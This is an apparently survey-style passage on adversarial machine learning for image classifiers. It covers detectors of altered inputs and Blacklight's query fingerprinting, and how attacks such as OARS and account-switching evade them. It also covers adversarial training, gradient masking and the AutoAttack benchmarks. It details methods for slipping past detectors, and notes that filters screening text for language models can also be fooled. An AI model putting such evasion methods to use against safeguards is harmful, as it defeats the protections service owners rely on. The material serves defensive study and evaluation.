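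Tramèr used the proof to check the published claims for 14 detectors. He worked out the robust accuracy that each claim implied and compared it with that of the best known classifier at half the distance. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier better than any then known. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75 per cent at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier managed 30 per cent at 1.45. For three of the twelve, the implied accuracy exceeded the best known by seven points or less, which is weaker evidence against them, although Tramèr's calculation tends to understate what the detectors claimed. The twelve included three from papers that Carlini and Wagner had retested. Tramèr thought the claims were inflated mainly because most researchers had not tested their detectors against adaptive attacks.

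The proof does not show that robust detection is impossible, because the classifier it describes would have to search every nearby input, which is impractical for a deep network. A strong detector is implausible only if such slow classifiers are as hard to build as fast ones. Tramèr believes they are, since a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power, but he says nobody knows for certain.

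The factor of two is also a real gain for detection. Among defences with proven guarantees on CIFAR-10, one classifier reached 39 per cent accuracy against changes of 4/255, and one detector reached 37 per cent against changes of 8/255. The proof also requires a measure of distance in which two steps never lead farther than their combined length. Stickers and patches are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, which does not meet this condition, so the result does not apply to attacks of this kind.

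### Detectors proposed in 2026

Researchers still propose new detectors, and some now test them against attackers who know how they work. For *USAD* (2026), a team ran such an attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with full access to both the classifier and the detector. The attack looks for changes within a fixed budget that maximise

classification loss − detection statistic

Raising the loss pushes the pictures towards wrong labels, and lowering the statistic makes them look natural. The statistic, such as maximum mean discrepancy, compares a set of altered pictures with a set of natural ones, so the attacker has to make the whole set look natural.

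The objective follows the approach of 2017, but it has no weight to balance its two terms, the loss and the statistic. If the loss is much larger, the search will do little to avoid detection, and if the statistic is much larger, it will produce natural-looking pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. A good result against this attack would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive. Attacks with several weights would make a stronger test.

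The detector for vision-language models was tested on pictures from the same collection, pictures from a different collection, and pictures altered by a different attack. The last two tests show whether the detector works on unfamiliar material, but not whether it works against an attacker who includes it in the attack's objective, as Carlini and Wagner did.

The same caution applies to filters that screen text for large language models, because a filter that checks each text separately is also a classifier that people can try to fool.

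### Where simple checks help

A validity check rejects inputs that break a fixed rule, such as a pixel value outside the permitted range or a file whose stated length does not match its contents. Even an attacker who knows the rule has to follow it to pass the check. Legitimate inputs seldom break such rules, so false alarms are rare and an alert is usually worth investigating even when malicious inputs are scarce.

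Rules reduce the number of features the attacker can change. Suppose the filter's owner can compare 40 of the 100 features with an independent record, such as the mail server's log of where a message came from. The attacker can no longer alter these without setting off an alert. Shifting each of the remaining 60 features by ε lowers the score by 6ε, so the necessary shift rises from 0.05 to 0.083 per feature. A limit on the range of each feature would also stop the attacker who moves one feature by 5.

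Such checks suit the crude alterations that attackers outside the laboratory often use, and BlackBerry added tamper checks to Cylance's parser for a similar purpose. They do much less against faint changes, since a photograph with every pixel shifted by 0.05 is still a valid photograph. A rule that only describes the training data can also reject honest inputs. MNIST digits normally have a blank border, but an honest user might well write a digit that touches the edge.

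ENISA recommends checks on format, consistency and anomalies as defences against poisoning and against inputs that crash or overload a system, but not against evasion. Leaving out evasion is reasonable for photographs. But the same checks can make evasion harder for program files and network traffic, which must follow strict rules to work. Even so, the attack on Magika showed that a file format can leave an attacker plenty of bytes to change.

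## Blacklight: detecting an attack from a run of similar queries

The detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke looked for something unusual in the altered inputs themselves. The owner of a model on a server can also look for an attack by comparing queries with one another, because an attacker who searches by trial and error has to send many nearly identical inputs.

The label-only attack on the hundred-feature filter produces a run of similar queries. The attacker takes an item near the boundary and sends 100 copies of it, each with a different feature raised by 0.02, so any two copies differ in only two features. If honest items vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 per feature, two of them are typically about 7 apart in straight-line distance, while two of the attacker's copies are only about 0.03 apart. Checking for such closely spaced queries is called stateful detection,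 because the system has to keep a record of earlier queries.

### A history for each account

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed saving each customer's queries for a limited time. For every new picture, the system finds the 50 most similar pictures in that customer's history and averages the distances to them. If the average falls below a threshold, the system treats the query as part of an attack and cancels the account. They set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1 per cent of the training pictures if these arrived in random order, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate.

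Comparing pixels directly would not work well, since rotating a picture slightly changes most of them. The system instead uses a neural network that turns each picture into a short list of numbers. Training this network minimises

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

where e₁ and e₂ are the lists for two versions of the same picture, and e₃ and e₄ are the lists for two different pictures. The first term brings versions of a picture together, and the second moves different pictures apart until the distance between them is at least m.

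Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tried to evade their own detector with an attack they called query blinding. The attacker rotates, shifts or otherwise alters each picture before sending it, then works out from the answer what the model would have returned for the original. They reported that the detector withstood this attack.

The system's weakness is that it tracks queries by account. It cannot react until an account has sent about 50 similar pictures, and the attacker keeps the answers to those. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran an attack that moved to a new account after each ban. The model answered 322 of its 328 queries, and the attack succeeded. A more careful attacker could find out how many queries trigger a ban and send fewer. At 30 queries per account, the 110 queries against the hundred-feature filter would take four accounts.

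Storing all customers' queries in one history would close this gap, but comparing a query with a million earlier ones took 12 seconds, while the model needed 50 milliseconds to classify a small picture.

### How Blacklight makes a fingerprint

Blacklight keeps a single store for all accounts and makes the comparison cheap. It handles each picture in five steps:

1. **Round the pixel values.** Blacklight adds a secret random number, the salt, to each value between 0 and 255, wraps the result round if it passes the top of the range, and divides the range into steps of q = 50. With a salt of 37, pixel values of 120 and 124 both fall into step 3.
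2. **Cut the picture into windows.** It lays the rounded values out in one long row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and so gives 3,053 overlapping windows. For larger ImageNet pictures the windows are 50 values long.
3. **Hash each window.** A one-way hash function, also salted, turns each window into a number.
4. **Keep the 50 highest hashes.** These are the picture's fingerprint. The same picture always gives the same fingerprint, but an attacker cannot predict which windows will count.
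5. **Compare.** If more than 25 of the 50 hashes match those of any one stored fingerprint, Blacklight flags the query and refuses to answer it.

The owner empties the store periodically, for example once a day. Blacklight uses the rounded values only for detection, and the model classifies the original picture.

An input to the hundred-feature filter would have 91 overlapping windows of 10 features. Two of the attacker's copies differ in two features, which affect at most 20 windows, so at least 71 hashes would match even if rounding did not remove the nudges.

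Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, an earlier version of the paper, give an upper limit on the chance of a flag. Suppose two pictures have N windows each and D of the hashes differ. If the fingerprint has S hashes and the threshold is T, then

chance of a flag ≤ Σ C(N − D, k) × C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), for k from T + 1 up to S

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The sum is the chance of drawing more than T shared hashes in a random selection of S. For a CIFAR-10 picture the limit is 99 per cent if two thirds of the hashes are the same, 44 per cent if half are, and less than one in a million if a fifth are. The rates measured in tests were close to these limits.

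The closer two queries are, the more hashes they share. If every value changes by one level out of 255, each has a 2 per cent chance of moving to another step, and about two thirds of the 20-value windows stay the same. If every value changes by 13 levels, roughly the usual budget of 0.05, fewer than one window in a hundred stays the same. Blacklight therefore works only if some of the attacker's queries differ by much less than the budget. In the attacks that Li and colleagues studied, consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of benign images.

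### Detection rates, costs and false alarms

Li and colleagues ran eight query attacks on four image collections, with each attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. Blacklight detected every attack. When it refused the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The table gives some of the ImageNet results. SurFree is a label-only attack that searches for a good direction without estimating gradients.

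| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries without Blacklight | Queries until first detection | Share of queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited attack of Ilyas and colleagues | 99% | 11,201 | 2 | 99.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% |
| SurFree | 100% | 8,783 | 7 | 97.6% |
| Boundary Attack | 74% | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% |

The Boundary Attack moves towards the original image slowly, so its early queries are less alike. On the three datasets of smaller images, Blacklight flagged only about 64 per cent of them, but the attack still failed.

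A fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, so a million take about 2 gigabytes. At 300 million pictures a day, the load that Li and colleagues cite for Facebook, a day's fingerprints would take about half a terabyte. Checking a small picture took 4 to 8 milliseconds regardless of how many fingerprints were stored, and 0.4 milliseconds on a graphics processor. An ImageNet picture took 20 milliseconds on the same processor.

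Blacklight rarely raised false alarms on ordinary photographs. It flagged 0.37 per cent of a million ImageNet pictures and, on average, the same share of Flickr photographs found with 20 search words. The rates for individual words ranged from 0.03 to 1.01 per cent. At Facebook's volume, a rate of 0.37 per cent would still mean about 1.1 million refusals a day.

Li and colleagues also removed exact copies before this test, about 1,000 in every 80,000 Flickr pictures. On a real platform, people upload the same picture repeatedly, and Blacklight would refuse every copy after the first. The owner could safely exempt exact copies if the model always gives the same output for the same input, because the attacker learns nothing new from a repeated output.

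A version for text, tested on film reviews, caught three attacks at the second query and flagged 0.49 per cent of honest texts.

### Attackers who know about the store

Li and colleagues tried to evade their own system. One attacker changed at least one value in every window by enough to change the window's hash. When the rounding step had no salt, this attacker could discover the step size and window length by sending pairs of queries, and then succeeded up to 25 per cent of the time. Adding the salt reduced the success rate to zero. An attacker who was told the settings got queries past the detector, but the changes were so large that the answers no longer helped the search. Another attacker stopped at each refusal and waited for the daily reset. At that rate, the fastest attack would have taken about three years.

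*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a better approach, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), which uses the refusals as information. The attacker first sends noisy copies of a picture and adjusts the strength of the noise until the system refuses only a chosen share of them, which reveals roughly how far apart queries must be. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack with nudges of that size, discarding any query that the system refuses and drawing another. OARS also lengthens the attack's steps and changes how it searches for the boundary, because bisection places queries ever closer together.

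Feng and colleagues added OARS to six existing attacks, including HopSkipJump and Square Attack, and tested them against Blacklight, the account-based detector and two other defences, one of which protects a malware classifier. The defences ran continuously, and the attacker did not know which one was in use, or whether any was. The best adapted attacks raised the success rate from near zero to almost 100 per cent against each of the four defences, on multiple datasets. Modifying the defences in several ways made little difference.

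The same idea works on the hundred-feature filter. Suppose the owner refuses any item within a distance of 0.8 of an earlier one. Honest items are about 7 apart, so the rule will almost never affect them. The attacker bisects between a blocked item and a passing one, but has to stop after three rounds because the fourth query would be too close to an earlier one. This leaves a passing item with a score between −0.125 and 0. The attacker now raises each feature by 1.3 instead of 0.02, which moves the score by 0.13 and still reveals the sign of the weight. The copies are 1.3 from the starting item and about 1.8 from one another, so the filter answers them all. The attack takes 103 queries, fewer than the 110 it took without the defence. The attacker has to bisect from a blocked item other than the one they want to get through, because the final evasive version is only 0.5 from that original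 and the filter would refuse it if it had already received the original.

This attacker can use long nudges without any disadvantage, but against a deep network they give poorer estimates, so Li and colleagues expected that evading detection would hinder the attack's progress. Feng and colleagues showed that an attacker can find nudges long enough to avoid refusal and short enough to be useful.

### Ban, refuse or mislead

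Chen, Carlini and Wagner wanted the system to ban the account, perhaps after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker could not tell which query had triggered the ban. Li and colleagues objected that an honest customer would lose the account after a false alarm, while an attacker could open another. They also considered sending false answers, but this takes more computation and record-keeping, and a false answer might accidentally be valid. They chose to refuse detected queries, which does little harm to honest users but works only if the system catches nearly every attack query.

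Refusal is also the signal that OARS depends on. False answers would hide that signal, but an honest customer whose picture resembled an earlier one would get a wrong label without warning. A fourth option, which Li and colleagues do not list, is to repeat the answer given to the earlier picture. This would usually be right for an honest near-duplicate, and to an attacker a small change would seem to have no effect. An attacker could still measure the distance needed to avoid a match by moving two pictures with different labels towards each other until their answers coincided. If the first picture in the store was an adversarial example, later honest versions would also get its wrong label.

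### What the store reveals

Stateful detection requires the owner to store information about every customer's pictures. Chen, Carlini and Wagner gave privacy as one reason to store short encodings instead of the pictures. Blacklight's salted hashes reveal less, but they still reveal something. A window of 20 rounded values has about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible contents, few enough for a thief who also had the salts to search. The 50 windows would cover at most a third of a CIFAR-10 picture, with each value rounded to one of six levels, and less than 2 per cent of an ImageNet picture.

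A shared store can also leak information through its refusals. An outsider who has a copy of a photograph can send it to the service, and a refusal indicates that someone has already submitted nearly the same picture since the last reset. The outsider could also send a picture first so that the service refuses it when the owner submits it. Keeping a separate history for each account avoids both problems, but an attacker can then avoid detection by spreading queries across many accounts.

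### Camera stills and the history of scores

Some legitimate users routinely send near-duplicate images. Blacklight flagged 1.74 per cent of frames from YouTube videos of faces, after Li and colleagues had removed exact copies. False alarms are a much bigger problem with fixed cameras, probably because the background stays the same from one frame to the next. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), Lee, Fang and Chang sent Blacklight 100 sequences of successive camera stills. It flagged 96 with its ImageNet settings and all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings.

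Their own detector, published in June 2026, adds a second check. It first collects runs of similar queries, using coarser rounding than Blacklight and, for ImageNet pictures, a lower threshold of 7 matching windows out of 75. For each run of at least 15 queries, it lists the model's scores for the class the model gave the first picture. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test of whether values depend on earlier ones. An attack's scores should drift, because each query builds on previous answers, while the scores of camera stills should vary without a pattern. The owner can run this check even if customers see only labels.

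The table shows how many sequences each system flagged out of 100 of each kind, with 50 ImageNet-sized pictures in a sequence.

| Kind of sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, retuned for accuracy | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five query attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

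Retuning Blacklight removed the false alarms but also more than half of the detections. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) studied this trade-off mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and derived upper limits on the detection rates of a broad class of similarity measures.

The new detector had a perfect score, but its true false positive rate is unlikely to be zero, because its statistical test flags about 2.5 per cent of patternless sequences by design. Lee and colleagues reported an average false positive rate of 6 per cent on ImageNet, and 9 per cent in the worst case, for a mixed stream in which 2,000 of the 7,000 legitimate pictures were camera stills.

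The third row of the table shows a more serious problem. Lee and colleagues treat noisy copies of one picture as honest queries, but an attacker estimating a gradient also sends such copies. They did not test the attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which works this way. The attacker of the hundred-feature filter could also send the 100 nudged copies in random order. The scores would then move up or down by 0.002 with no pattern over time, and the second check would probably let the copies through.

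Lee and colleagues tested OARS, but only against the first check. It failed on all 20 pictures from each collection, with up to 50,000 queries per picture. But their version of OARS also did much worse against Blacklight than Feng and colleagues' version had, with success rates of 35 and 55 per cent on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Its failure against their own detector is therefore weak evidence that a well-tuned attack would fail.

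They also evaded Blacklight without OARS. Their modified Boundary Attack changes one value in each block of 20 by a full rounding step of 50 levels, up or down at random, before it sends a query. This is a root-mean-square change of 0.044, within the 0.05 that Li and colleagues allowed for the Boundary Attack. They report that the modified attack got past the recommended settings with the salt in place, although Li and colleagues had found no successes with a similar idea. They show one resulting picture and give no success rate.

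### Attacks with hardly any trail

Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of the attacks made with DPAttack, the label-only attack that needs about 20 queries on live services, although DPAttack includes no special step to avoid detection. The small number of queries cannot fully explain this, because Blacklight usually needs only two to eight to detect an attack. A likelier reason is that the queries differ too much from one another, because DPAttack reverses the direction of the change over large areas of the picture at once. At a budget of 0.05, a reversed value moves by about 25 levels, half a rounding step, so it has an even chance of landing in a different step. A window containing ten such values keeps its hash about once in a thousand times.

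Lee and colleagues' detector would probably also be too slow. It needs at least 15 similar queries before it can run its second check, and in their tests it identified attacks within 20 queries on average for CIFAR-10 and 45 for ImageNet. By then DPAttack has usually finished. Stateful detection is more useful against targeted attacks, which still take far more queries.

An attacker who sends a single picture prepared on a surrogate model leaves no run of similar queries for Blacklight to detect, so Li and colleagues suggest combining Blacklight with a model trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this combination stopped every attack made with Papernot and colleagues' surrogate method, and Blacklight detected query attacks as well as before. That method dates from 2016, however, so the result is weak evidence about current attacks, which fool commercial models by using several public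 encoders at once.

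## Adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark

Adversarial training changes a model's weights so that moving an input in the model's weak directions has less effect. The defences in the last few sections leave the model unchanged, and either make those directions harder to find or look for signs that someone is using them. Most of the evidence for adversarial training comes from the CIFAR-10 photographs, with the attacker allowed to change each colour value by up to 8/255 (about 0.03). An ordinary network labels about 95 per cent of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but no network comes close to that under attack.

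### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no value in δ larger than ε

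Here θ stands for the weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. The inner part represents the attack on the network, and the outer part represents training the network to withstand it. If the highest loss for a picture is low enough, no change within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

Nobody can compute the highest loss exactly for a large network, so the team estimated it with projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, where each colour value is a level from 0 to 255, training on one picture went as follows:

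1. Start from a random point within 8 levels of the original picture.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each colour value.
3. Move every value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring back to the limit any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken seven steps.
6. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture, using its correct label.

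The method depends on the search finding something close to the worst case. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The searches ended in different places but at similar losses. The team conjectured that a network that withstood this attack would withstand any other gradient-based attack.

### Why the filter gives up some features

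For the hundred-feature filter, the worst case is the drop of 10ε already calculated. If the margin is the distance of an item's score from zero on the correct side, then

worst-case margin = margin − ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀|) = margin − 10ε

At ε = 0.03, the worst-case perturbation reduces the malicious item's margin from 0.5 to 0.2. Adversarial training uses this smaller margin, and because the reduction grows with the size of the weights, it penalises large weights.

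Training has to take weight away from features whose penalty exceeds their contribution to the margin. Halving every weight would not help, since it halves both the margin and the penalty. At a budget of 0.05, a feature with a weight of 0.1 has a penalty of 0.005. If the feature points to the correct class by only 0.04 on average, it contributes 0.004, so the filter is safer without it.

Suppose that 90 of the features are like this and the other ten point to the correct class by 0.1 each. If every feature also varies independently around its average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the two possible filters compare like this:

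| Filter | Average margin | Correct on unaltered items | Correct after the worst shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all 100 features | 0.46 | 82% | 47% |
| Uses only the ten strong features | 0.10 | 74% | 62% |

The second filter withstands the attack better but does not use 90 features that carry real evidence. Each of these features provides only weak evidence. They are useful only in combination, and an attacker can cancel their combined evidence with a tiny change.

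### What training changed in 2017

After ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly. Under attack, accuracy after ordinary training is nil. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, lists a similar network whose accuracy falls from 94.8 per cent to 0.0. The table shows the adversarially trained network's results at an attack budget of 8/255.

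| Attack | Pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast Gradient Sign Method, one step | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 7 steps, computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, computed on an ordinary copy | 86.0% |

In the last row, adversarial examples made on an ordinary network hardly affected the robust network. An attacker who relies on a surrogate therefore needs a robust one, and even examples made on a robust surrogate did less damage than those made with direct access to the weights.

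Robust networks also had to be larger. Some small networks trained against the strong attack gave every picture the same label. A decision boundary that stays at least the full perturbation budget away from every picture is more complicated than one that only separates the classes, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many rival defences of the period seemed to work as well as adversarial training without its drawbacks. One was defensive distillation, which ENISA still named in 2021. It trains one network on another's output probabilities, and both networks divide their logits by a large number, called the temperature, during training. The finished network skips this division, so its logits are many times larger than usual.

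The same thing happens to the hundred-feature filter if its owner multiplies every weight by 100. The malicious item now scores 50, and the probability that it is malicious differs from 1 by about 2 parts in 10²², so a computer working at ordinary precision stores it as exactly 1. Small changes to the features do not alter the stored number, so an attacker who measures the slope of the probability finds zero. But every weight still has the same sign, and a shift of just over 0.05 still gets the item past the filter. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which defeated distillation in 2017, can work from the logits, which are not flattened. *Trans-defense* (2025) still used distillation as a comparison and tested it only with standard attacks.

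Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the defences depended on hiding the gradient, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The designs hid the gradient in three ways, and each had a remedy:

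- **Steps with no usable slope.** If the hundred-feature filter rounds its inputs, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value alone, and the measured gradient is zero. The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the score but ignores it when computing the gradient, and the signs of the weights reappear.
- **Randomness.** A gradient from one random draw points the wrong way for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
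- **Very long calculations.** The gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on its way back through the steps. The attacker substitutes a simpler calculation or searches over different variables.

Four of the defences fared as follows. The two sets of figures come from different attacks on the same kind of defence.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
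|---|---|---|
| Coding each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the picture from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the picture at random | 33% | 0% |
| Redrawing the picture with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training worked less well with the pixel coding than without it. In the same study, the network of Mądry and colleagues, which used no coding, kept 47 per cent accuracy under attack. The coded network had trained against a weaker attack that worked poorly on the ones and zeros, so it had not learned to withstand a strong one. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of the uncoded network below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

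They also listed signs that a defence is hiding its gradient:

- One large step fools the network more often than many small ones.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- Some pictures survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

None of these should happen if the attack is working. With no limit on the change, for example, the attacker could turn every picture the same shade of grey. But a defence can hide its gradient without showing any of the signs, so the list is not a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat it as one.

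### A standard test

In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. A network gets credit for a picture only if it withstands all four, which is stricter than reporting the accuracy under each attack separately. If two attacks each fool a network on 40 pictures out of 100, but only 20 of those pictures are the same, its accuracy is 60 per cent under each attack alone and 40 per cent when it must withstand both.

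*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) names the four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size. One raises the ordinary loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves that ratio unchanged, which removes the effect that protected distilled networks. The third attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth is Square Attack, which gradient masking does not hinder.

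In 2020, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published defences. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), many of the original papers had overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 points. RobustBench, also from 2020, ranks networks by their AutoAttack results. When ENISA called in 2021 for benchmarks of how well controls work, RobustBench already provided one for this type of attack.

AutoAttack does not adapt to each defence, so RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, which can change the ranking. *MeanSparse* (2024) inserts a step into a trained network that replaces values close to their average with that average. This removes many of an attacker's nudges, along with the gradient in the same places. The best MeanSparse network scored 75.3 per cent against AutoAttack, which would be the record. An attack that ignored the step when computing gradients reduced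 this to 73.1 per cent, slightly below the 73.7 per cent of the same network without the step. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gave 75.3 per cent as the record.

### From 44 to 74 per cent

The table follows the main advances on RobustBench at a budget of 8/255. It uses the lowest accuracy under any known attack.

| Year | What was new | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.1% | 44.0% |
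| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million pictures from an image generator | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated pictures and a larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2018 network's 44.0 per cent is less than two points below what Mądry and colleagues measured themselves, so their conjecture about gradient attacks has held up well for that network.

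Much of the later progress came from training on more data. No entry trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training pictures does better than about 58 per cent. The 2024 record still ranked first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.2 per cent of unaltered pictures and 42.7 per cent under attack.

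### Scaling up, and the comparison with people

The record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted a formula to the results:

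loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the team estimated the other symbols from the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E does not. Higher-quality generated pictures lower E, but the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 per cent even with perfect ones.

According to the formula, the previous record-holder had too many weights for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of the size, trained with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher.

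Reaching the plateau would take a very large amount of computation. Training took about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training pictures. A network with 300 million weights trained on 500 million pictures therefore needs about 10²¹ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

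The estimate of human accuracy comes from a small study. The record network got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures wrong. Three members of the research team labelled those 2,629 pictures and got about 64 per cent right. Assuming they would also have got the other 7,371 right, people would score 90.5 per cent overall, close to the predicted plateau.

The team judged that the attack had left no clear view of the original object in 727 of the pictures. Some of these looked like nothing in particular, and 39 per cent of them looked enough like a different object to mislead most of the people too. A network that gives the same wrong answer as most people has hardly made a mistake. Without the 727 pictures, the network scores 79.5 per cent and people score 96.5 per cent, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

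The comparison favours people, because the attacker designed the changes to fool the network. Three raters from one team are also too few for a precise estimate. The better-supported finding is that a budget of 8/255 can change what some of these small pictures show, which makes a score of 100 per cent unattainable.

### The cost of training

Attacking every picture in ten steps makes a round of training take about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. One-step training takes much less, and for the hundred-feature filter it would work just as well, because the filter's gradient is the same everywhere. A deep network, however, can learn a loss surface on which the single step does no harm but an attack with several smaller steps still succeeds. Mądry and colleagues saw this in 2017 when they trained networks with the one-step Fast Gradient Sign Method, and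 researchers now call the sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) shows that fast methods are still fragile. Its one-step method collapsed in about half of the training runs. With an added safeguard, none of the four runs collapsed, and they reached 50.5 per cent on ResNet-18, about half a point above the best earlier fast method. Training with several steps still did better, but took several times as much computation. *SORA* (2026) argues that many fast methods also need compute-heavy tuning to avoid collapse, which their published compute figures leave out.

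The difference grows at larger budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares ten-step training with a method that needs less computation, at four increasing budgets. Accuracy under attack fell from 40 per cent to 28 and then to zero with the lighter method, and from 47 per cent to 33, 22 and 11 with ten-step training.

### The cost in accuracy

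Papers on robust networks rarely state how accurate an ordinary network would have been. Bunzel worked this out for 186 networks on RobustBench. The 98 trained for the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget classified 87.5 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly on average, 12.0 points below the best ordinary network and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of similar design. The second figure is the fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, although Bunzel had to use a related design for comparison for about half of the networks. The corresponding loss was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 on ImageNet at half the budget.

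Whether the lost accuracy is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the service with a million inputs a day, 100 of them hostile, handles pictures like those in CIFAR-10. By RobustBench's figures, replacing the ordinary network with the record one would add about 11,000 mistakes a day on unaltered pictures and prevent about 74 successful attacks. The change would reduce total harm only if a successful attack did more than about 150 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. With Mądry and colleagues' network of 2017, the ratio would have been about 1,700. The figure of 150 is probably slightly too low, since an ordinary network the same size as the record one would probably be more accurate than the one in the comparison.

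Some owners can reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy by combining two networks. One entry on RobustBench mixes the answers of an accurate network and a robust one, and gets 95.2 per cent of unaltered pictures right and 69.7 per cent under attack. This lowers robustness by four points and raises ordinary accuracy by a point and a half.

### Attacks outside the budget

A network learns to resist the changes used in its training, but this can make it weaker against other changes. The filter that kept only its ten strong features withstands a faint shift of every feature better than the original filter does. However, its average margin is only 0.10, so an attacker can defeat it by moving one feature by just over 1. The original's average margin is 0.46, so one feature would have to move by more than 4.6. Training against faint changes has therefore made the filter weaker against attacks like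 the one on Cylance, which changed a few features by large amounts.

Athalye and colleagues noted the same limit in real networks, where training only on changes bounded by ℓ∞ (the largest change to any single value) gives limited protection under other measures. They cited *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), which describes an attack on the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on handwritten digits. *Auto-ART* tested ten networks from RobustBench under several measures and reported an average drop of 23.5 points. This figure is rough because the paper's table of networks contains labelling errors.

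An owner can train a network against several kinds of image change at once, but each added kind increases the computation needed. Someone choosing a network from a ranking should first ask whether the attackers they expect would stay within the ranking's limit on image changes. A fraudster who puts a sticker on a document, for example, would exceed that limit.

### Proof instead of testing

The 73.7 per cent covers only attacks that researchers have tried, and a better attack could lower it. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network provably labels correctly under every attack within the budget. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than this. One small network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.2 per cent and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.6 per cent, so a better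 attack could lower the second figure by at most about 0.4 points. But the network labels only 44.7 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly.

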